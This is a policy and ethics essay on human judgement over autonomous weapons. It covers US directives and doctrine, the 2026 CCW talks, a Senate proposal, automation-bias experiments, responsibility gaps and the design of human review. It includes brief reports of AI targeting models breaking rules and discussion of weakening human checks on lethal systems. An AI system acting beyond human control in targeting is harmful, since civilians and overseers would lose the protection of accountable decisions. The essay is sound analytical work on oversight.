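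People who use the weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement. An ally's caveat or a host state's refusal is therefore most likely to affect their decisions if it is written into one of these.

### An overdue update

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update was reportedly still under review in late September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since. The directive's 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

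The memorandum gives only a few hints about the new version. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when necessary. That definition is closer to supervision with the power to intervene than to human approval of each strike. Commanders remain accountable, but under a clause about free speech, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. The memorandum mentions harm to civilians in war only in its opening section, as something AI can help minimise.

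The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), warned that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. That is possible, but Trump did not tell the Pentagon to drop the phrase about human judgement.

The memorandum also limits what suppliers can demand. The Pentagon must ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. It must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though temporary waivers are possible. The AI company Anthropic had already fallen out with the department over this issue. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*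 (2026) mentions a new government requirement for "any lawful use".

There is a good argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should set these rules. But a contract that required human approval would have added a safeguard if the government's own policy did not require it.

### The April targeting doctrine

The US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates a move towards AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight, but it does not replace the directive. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV, has more detail.

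The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine cautions commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

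In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is more than the directive requires. But the official did not define "critical", and a statement to a journalist is much easier to change than a directive. Legislators and allies also cannot easily compare the promise with the doctrine, because its latest public edition dates from 2018.

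### A Senate proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the directive's phrase more specific in its draft of the defence authorisation bill for 2027. According to Arms Control Association, the draft, which the committee finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways for people to intervene, end an attack or take manual control;
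- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy.

The committee also proposed writing the existing review process into law, creating a database of failures and near misses, and banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

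A weapon that lost its radio link could not keep attacking if Congress read the supervision requirement strictly, but a looser reading might let a weapon designed for supervision attack when nobody could supervise it. It could also be difficult to provide the record of "logic" for a neural network.

The draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. These committee proposals become law only if both chambers keep them in the final act.

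### The elements adopted in September

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On the night of 4–5 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible instrument. The group did not decide whether such an instrument should be binding.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the elements describe lethal autonomous weapons, include restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law, and affirm that compliance requires human control and judgement.

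The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On the last day, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the words "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript, he distinguishes a particular formation that the attackers have identified from a category within which the weapon itself selects targets. Only the second case falls within the description. A munition sent to one warehouse would probably fall outside it, but one sent to look for ammunition stores would fall inside.

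Earlier drafts went further. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also included a provision against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). Some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had.

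More cuts followed in the last two days. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text lost its references to ethics, design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report, adds that the two delegations succeeded in removing a requirement that a human verify a target identified by AI before the strike.

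The text was not yet public when the first reports appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so early criticism came largely from campaigners who had followed the talks. Diplomats confirmed at a meeting the following week that substantial content had been removed, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Neither country named the states responsible.

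UNN's headline overstates the effect. Removing a safeguard from a non-binding text does not make any attack lawful, and Article 57 still requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify a target. The text no longer settles whether software may perform the final check just before the strike. Some of the idea of predictability remains, since in den Bosch described a requirement that it be possible to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

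The final text also narrowed the draft's scope from all international law to IHL alone, according to Human Rights Watch. This cut matters more for host states, because their right to refuse an attack on their territory comes from other parts of international law. That right still exists, but a weapons reviewer who used the elements as a checklist could miss it.

### Two more years of talks

The treaty's five-yearly Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

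The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said binding rules were still possible. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of about 55 per cent. Campaigners counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. These numbers measure different things, since a state can vote for a resolution without promising to join a treaty.

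The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The General Assembly decides by majority and could start treaty talks, though it cannot force any state to join the resulting treaty. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions negotiated outside the CCW and concluded treaties without several of the main military powers. South Africa and South Korea argued in September for keeping the talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW, partly because those powers take part there.

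### What each side wants

The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing IHL. It would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those aimed at people, and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. In its August paper, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might use such weapons. Police may use force only as a last resort, and a weapon triggered by a person's presence could hardly meet that standard.

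Other treaty supporters share much of this view. Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law differently, and that more discussion alone will not settle the disputes. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch urged states in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to negotiate a protocol within a year, before armed forces come to depend on these weapons. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept one with both binding and non-binding parts.

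The United States opposed a binding agreement in November, according to a Yeni Şafak report citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. In September its delegate told the United Nations meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing international humanitarian law applies and when states should review modified weapons. The United States wanted states to share information voluntarily on how they comply, because the technology and state practice are changing fast. France, which would accept a mandate to negotiate, also listed the review of modified weapons among the gaps.

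Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the same meeting that IHL already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with the law, but insists that each state should choose what form that control takes. Other states can therefore learn very little from a Russian promise of human control about what Russia's weapons may do.

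Israel, Russia, the United States and India were among the states that prevented negotiations at the previous Review Conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). At earlier meetings, Israeli delegates argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomy could bring humanitarian as well as military benefits.

China has supported new law on these weapons, but in 2021 only on their use, which would leave states free to develop them. It also proposed a very narrow definition, which covers only indiscriminate lethal systems that have no human oversight and cannot be switched off, according to a US Congressional Research Service summary quoted in Breaking Defense (2023). Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would constrain China little. In September 2026, China supported developing rules further within the CCW and called for the next mandate to be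 acceptable to everyone.

Britain welcomed the September elements and wants the work to stay in the CCW, with legal, military and technical experts involved and broad support for each step. In its 2022 defence policy on AI, it rejects weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Under that policy, people can be involved by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. Britain has generally preferred guidance on existing law to a new treaty.

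### The wordings applied to the clinic

Nearly all these states can endorse phrases about human judgement or control because each allows several readings. Suppose the force launches a weapon at dusk to search the district for ammunition stores, and after midnight the weapon finds the grain warehouse beside the clinic.

| Wording | Where it appears | Must a person approve the attack on the warehouse? | What must people understand? |
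|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg | Yes, if this is a "critical operational decision" | Not specified |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09 | Not necessarily, since approving the mission may be enough | How to operate the weapon |
| Control and human judgment | The UN elements, as delegations quoted them | Not specified | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and likely effects |
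| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many treaty supporters | In stricter versions; others rely on tight limits on area, time and targets | How the weapon works and how it could go wrong |

"Human in the loop" is the easiest of these to check, because someone either approved the strike on the warehouse or didn't. But it sets no standard for the approval, so an officer who looked at the warehouse for only 20 seconds and never learned about the clinic would satisfy it.

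Under the American directive, one commander might decide that each target in a town with a clinic needs approval. Another might consider a four-hour limit and an up-to-date no-strike list sufficient. Both could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The law still requires them to consider the patients, but that phrase does not specify how.

The UN wording leaves a similar choice. Before the adoption, Turkey told the UN meeting that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. On that reading, the weapon could attack the warehouse within limits that a person had authorised at dusk. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved the idea of human judgement and control from the section on existing IHL to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The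 word order may also matter. Drafts referred to "human judgement and control". If the final phrase is "control and human judgment", a state could argue that the control need not be human.

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding standard for the commander. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of such control. If the weapon recognised ammunition stores partly by the trucks that visit them, the commander would need to know that deliveries to the clinic might look the same. Critics can fairly object that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so a treaty that used the phrase would need to define it, for example by limiting how long the weapon may search and what it may attack.

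None of the four wordings mentions the ministry that must approve strikes near the clinic, or the ally that supplied the imagery. An officer could understand the weapon perfectly, study the warehouse for an hour and still approve an attack that the ministry had refused. The Senate draft comes closer because it would require compliance with rules of engagement, which can include conditions set by a ministry or an ally. A more direct rule would require the approving officer to confirm that each outside permission was still valid.

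Which rules apply also depends on whether the commander or the weapon chose the warehouse, though the people in the clinic would be in the same danger either way. If the commander chose it before launch, the UN elements would probably not apply, but the American directive would, because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

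## Why human judgement is given weight

People who want humans to make targeting decisions may be making either of two claims. The first is that people judge better than machines, which researchers could test by giving the same cases to officers and to a program and counting the errors. The second is that people ought to decide whom to kill even if they judge no better than machines. This claim concerns what people owe one another, so counting errors cannot settle it.

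The difference will matter more as software improves. If a program made fewer mistakes than officers do, the first claim would become a reason to remove the officers, but the second would be unaffected.

### The law addresses people

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the test of proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have concluded. A program has no legal duties, so if it alone weighs the civilian harm, one can argue that nobody has made the judgement the law requires. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees a similar risk in decision-support systems, because a commander may rely on software that appears to justify an unlawful decision.

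The best objection is that a commander can judge an attack before it happens. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that the law does not forbid a weapon merely because no person controls it at the moment of firing. In his view, the commander who launches it has decided on the attack and must consider what the weapon will do. Seven states, including the United States and Britain, took a similar view in draft articles submitted to the UN talks in 2023. The articles would require anyone assessing proportionality to consider whether civilians will be present where and when the weapon operates, and how well it performs.

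The law leaves room for commanders to delegate targeting decisions to a weapon, but their judgement covers only what they could foresee at launch. The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. An attacker must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a force launches a weapon at dusk and loses contact with it, and at midnight a clinic moves patients into a building beside the target. No person can notice the change and call off the attack. The weapon might detect the patients, but its software would then have to decide whether the harm had become excessive. This is a better argument for short missions in small areas than for human approval of every shot.

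### Context that nobody encoded

People can notice that something matters without being told to look for it. Reed gives an example in *Keep the Human in the Loop*. In the summer of 2022, he was serving with Ukraine's International Legion in a quiet sector of the Kharkiv region and wanted to drop a grenade from a drone on a Russian observation post. His platoon commander refused, because the Russians would take revenge and the platoon had no need to kill anyone there. The men in the post were lawful targets and no civilians seem to have been nearby, so a system that applied only the legal tests would have allowed the attack.

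A designer who heard this story could add a variable for quiet sectors, but the next commander might hold back for a reason no designer had thought of. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, similarly warns that an autonomous weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated.

This gap is arguably closing, since language models can already discuss situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and a program can watch more video than any officer. But the models that Li and colleagues tested apparently broke rules most often because they had not noticed that the rules applied.

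The argument also depends on where the person is. A platoon commander who has spent weeks in a sector knows things that are not in any database. An officer in a distant headquarters who sees only the software's summary may have less information than the software, so involving that officer adds little context.

### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision of his own that went wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

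Ramos thinks that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he concludes that AI should only inform a decision to kill, never make it. He objects mainly to autonomous weapons in close ground combat. He accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. On the ground, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks a soldier can infer what the child intends, while a computer only matches patterns. He rejects the view, which he associates with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that more data and computing power will solve this problem.

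His own story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines. He was an experienced leader with excellent support, and he reached the wrong conclusion because all his sources agreed. A machine that received the same reports might also have fired, but the account gives no reason to think it would have done worse. The story is better evidence that a decision-maker needs a source that can contradict the others.

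Ramos's case also illustrates the claim that people ought to decide. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, so the commander knew whom to question. The wounded men also knew who had given the order.

### The case for machine restraint

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, would draw the opposite lesson. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect. The US Navy's investigators used this term to explain why the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification.

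People also kill out of anger, fear and exhaustion. Reed once held a machine gun through a twenty-minute firefight in Iraq, with a house full of women and children in his sector, and never fired. But a former member of his later unit in Ukraine described men shooting bound prisoners after a fight. Reed writes that both restraint and its collapse are human. A machine doesn't feel rage and, as Arkin pointed out, can take the risk of holding fire.

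In 2013, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that a ban would be premature, since commanders could set conservative limits on civilian harm before launch and future machines might protect civilians better than soldiers do. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published the same year, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect automation to arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to forbid the next one. They also think that rejecting a machine that would spare civilians is itself a moral failure. These small steps began decades ago. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

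This argument is strong if the machines really are better, but this has not been shown. The targeting simulations discussed earlier had no human comparison group. Also, a machine will put itself at risk by holding fire only if its owner is willing to lose it. A commander with few drones left might set them to shoot sooner.

A machine would carry out a criminal order just as it would a lawful one, unless its designers had built in a block that the commander could not remove. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and got some of the villagers out. Robots might not have committed the massacre without orders. But if they had been ordered to kill everyone in the village, a force made up only of robots would have had no one to intervene as Thompson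 did.

### Experiments on automation bias

Many proposals try to combine the advantages of human and machine judgement by having a person check the machine. This works only if the person catches the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies, makes that less likely. The opposite error, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The *Vincennes* crew may have made this second error.

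*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports the largest military experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from its shape. Most then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A random half of the advice was wrong.

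Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. The advice must have contradicted the first answer in about half of the cases, so if people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

Knowledge of AI affected how often people changed their answer on an algorithm's advice. The estimated probability of a change rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discriminating.

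However, changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, especially one described as extensively tested and trained.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the civilians changed 23 per cent. The cadets deferred nearly twice as often to extensively tested advisers as to advisers still in training, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

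Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed with their decision, participants reversed it in most cases, even though the robot's disagreement was random.

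Professionals doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did realistic work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

Improving the software can make people worse at supervising it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crew in 2003 had similarly learned to trust a system with a good record.

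Asking people whether they trust a machine is also a poor substitute for testing how they respond to its advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in military decisions, found that participants often doubted a robot's moral understanding and that none said they had followed it blindly, but advice can influence people without their noticing. None of these experiments measured how often targeting staff caught a machine's errors in wartime.

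### Review time and the war in Iran

The time available for checking depends on simple arithmetic:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of targets.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The Pentagon's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. One person reviewing all the targets in those 24 hours without a break would have had at most 86 seconds for each, and ten people would have had about 14 minutes. The real times could have been longer, because planners can examine fixed targets weeks before a war begins. But if software produces ten times as many targets and the staff stays the same, the time available for each falls by 90 per cent.

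Armed forces also use such software to reduce staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps with the Maven system needed only 20 people before 2026 to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000. The smaller staff may produce target lists just as quickly, but it has far fewer people to notice, for example, that a building has become a school.

The best-supported claim about how the United States used AI in Iran is that it helped with the air strikes. In the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) states that American officials have confirmed this. The assurance that humans kept final authority over targets is weaker evidence, because it comes from Central Command's own commander, who has an obvious interest in giving it.

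Bloomberg's report that Maven greatly sped up work on targets has only moderate support because it rests largely on unnamed officials. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim but cite Katrina Manson, a journalist who covers the subject for Bloomberg, so they may not independently confirm it.

Other accounts are mainly interpretation. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan warns that faster targeting could make human judgement "procedural rather than reflective", which is plausible but not a measured result. In *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, Daitzman discusses reports of a sworn declaration that linked Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, to military targeting work, but he acknowledges that the public record does not establish that Grok selected targets or authorised strikes.

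None of these accounts reports how long an officer spent on each target. The best-known figure for any war, about 20 seconds in Gaza, is disputed, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The software could record when an officer opened and approved each file, so governments could find out how long reviews take.

### Who answers for a machine's killing

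The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons are wrong even if they make few mistakes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the pilot's place:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and they cannot foresee everything that an autonomous system will do.
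- The commander ordered the machine into battle, but did not choose this target and could not have predicted the choice.
- The machine did choose the target, but punishing it makes no sense because it can't suffer.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unethical if nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.

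Arguably, a commander is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI does not change the moral structure of war, since artillery and bombers had already increased the distance between those who use force and those who suffer from it, and AI continues that trend. Anderson and Waxman argue that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce civilian harm, and that the state could be held liable instead.

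These replies cover recklessness, but not the case where a commander launches a thoroughly tested weapon in good faith and it kills people who have surrendered. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and this commander had neither. A commander can also be liable for subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. The state might owe compensation, though no individual would be guilty.

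Nobody is criminally responsible when a soldier makes an honest mistake, so the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons is narrower than Sparrow suggests. The gap arises when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person had done it, and nobody was reckless in using the machine.

Legislators can reduce the gap by requiring the people responsible to be named in advance. A bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves AI. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. The word "or" seems to let the Pentagon choose oversight without approval of each attack.

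Naming a person as responsible can be unfair if that person has no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Conscientious Centaurs* argues that close involvement with autonomous weapons may contribute to moral injury in operators, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe to be wrong.

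Responsibility also covers the decision to build such weapons. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz objects to asking only what would make weapons legally compliant, and would ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future. The officer who approves a strike cannot answer that question, which is for governments.

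### Killed without anyone's decision

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. In his view, a person whom a machine selects and kills has been treated as an object, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. The victim also cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing is arbitrary unless a human being who understands what it means to take a life has made a considered decision to kill.

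The argument has supporters well beyond philosophy. The heads of the UN and the ICRC call the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in a joint appeal quoted by Savage Minds. A Washington Examiner columnist asks in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) what it means to honour an enemy's dignity and whether some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences.

Critics reply that war has rarely offered this kind of dignity. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and the soldiers cannot appeal to the crew. Requiring human control could also lead to more deaths. If attacks under human control would kill ten civilians by mistake and attacks by machines would kill eight, a government that insisted on human control would be accepting two more deaths.

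Asaro's supporters can answer that the artillery officer at least decided to attack that trench and could have decided otherwise. The difference is real but one of degree, since a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a particular trench has made almost the same decision. It is much greater when a weapon searches a whole district for people who match a description.

The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that select individual people. It hardly applies to the target of a strike on stored ammunition. Respecting the dignity of the patients in the clinic would require someone to have thought about them and accepted the risk to their lives. An officer who approved the strike in seconds without knowing the clinic was there would not meet that requirement either.

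### Someone to question and persuade

Allies and host states are affected by an armed force's decisions, but they also ask it questions, make requests, threaten to withdraw their help and expect apologies. If a partner state's ministry hears that a strike near a clinic is imminent, an official can phone the commander and explain that the patients have not yet left. After the attack that killed the World Central Kitchen workers, Australia was able to send an adviser to Israel to examine the decisions behind it. Courts can also call officers as witnesses.

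Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Western alliance has based its strength on moral legitimacy and shared values for eighty years. If so, a force that cannot explain its attacks to its allies may lose support it needs. The claim is hard to test, and allies have often continued to help after attacks they condemned.

An opponent could reply that a machine's log is more reliable evidence than an officer's testimony, because people forget and lie, and a good log records exactly what the system detected and when. For example, the Israeli military changed its account of the 2025 killings near Rafah only after a phone video contradicted it.

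But somebody has to keep the log and be willing to release it. Hehir reports that when journalists or others pressed the United States about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Keeping a log also does not ensure that the force will act differently next time.

This argument requires an official who understands the system, can change how the force uses it and must answer questions about it, but that official need not approve every shot. A minister or senior commander could fill the role for a whole class of attacks, as long as the ministry can still reach someone with the power to stop a particular attack.

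### More than a signature

If an officer's approval is supposed to protect civilians, the officer must have enough time, the right information and the power to refuse.

The time needed for a review depends on the target. An officer might need only seconds to confirm that a radar site in an empty desert is still transmitting. The grain warehouse would take much longer, because the officer would have to look at recent images, check who was in the clinic and confirm the ministry's permission. A force could set a minimum review time for each type of target and reduce the number of targets when it had too few reviewers. A minimum would not ensure that officers used the time well, but it would make a 20-second review of a target like the warehouse a visible breach of the rules.

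The officer's information must be partly independent of the software. Suppose the software passes 10 per cent of unlawful targets and an officer working separately would also miss 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the officer sees only the software's summary, the same bad record may cause both to err, and the combined rate could stay close to 10 per cent. At Minab, a second person reading the same database entry would have seen only that the school was listed as a military facility.

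The force could keep the judgements separate by having the officer assess the target before seeing the software's recommendation. The experiments on aircraft identification used this order, and many participants still changed their answers, so it is only a partial solution. The force could also require officers to give a reason for every change and check those reasons later.

Officers also need to practise without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had classified images with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A backup team that has spent months following the software's recommendations may therefore repeat the software's mistakes when working without it.

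Even with a "reject" button, a junior officer may hesitate to refuse a target that a general has already approved, or may expect a reprimand for slowing down the campaign. For the power to refuse to be real, the force should treat silence as a refusal, protect officers who refuse in good faith and record who overrules them. Officers must also be able to refuse until the attack can no longer be stopped, which is difficult if the weapon has no radio link.

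When a person cannot review each attack, human judgement has to be exercised before launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful human control" assumes too much step-by-step management of machines. It favours a model based on how commanders direct subordinates, by explaining the purpose of a mission, setting limits and leaving the details to them. This depends on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant ordered to destroy ammunition stores can ask whether the order includes one beside a clinic. If the weapon cannot ask, the commander has to think of the question in advance, and needs enough time and information to answer it and the authority to cancel the launch.

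A weapons reviewer can test whether human checks work. During an exercise, the force could insert 20 unlawful targets into a realistic list and count how many the officers reject. If they reject 15, their detection rate in that exercise is 75 per cent, though they may detect fewer after a week without proper sleep.

Refusal rates in real operations also help show how often officers approve wrong targets. If audits find that 10 per cent of the software's nominations are wrong, and officers reject only 1 per cent of all nominations, then officers have approved at least 9 wrong targets in every 100 nominations.
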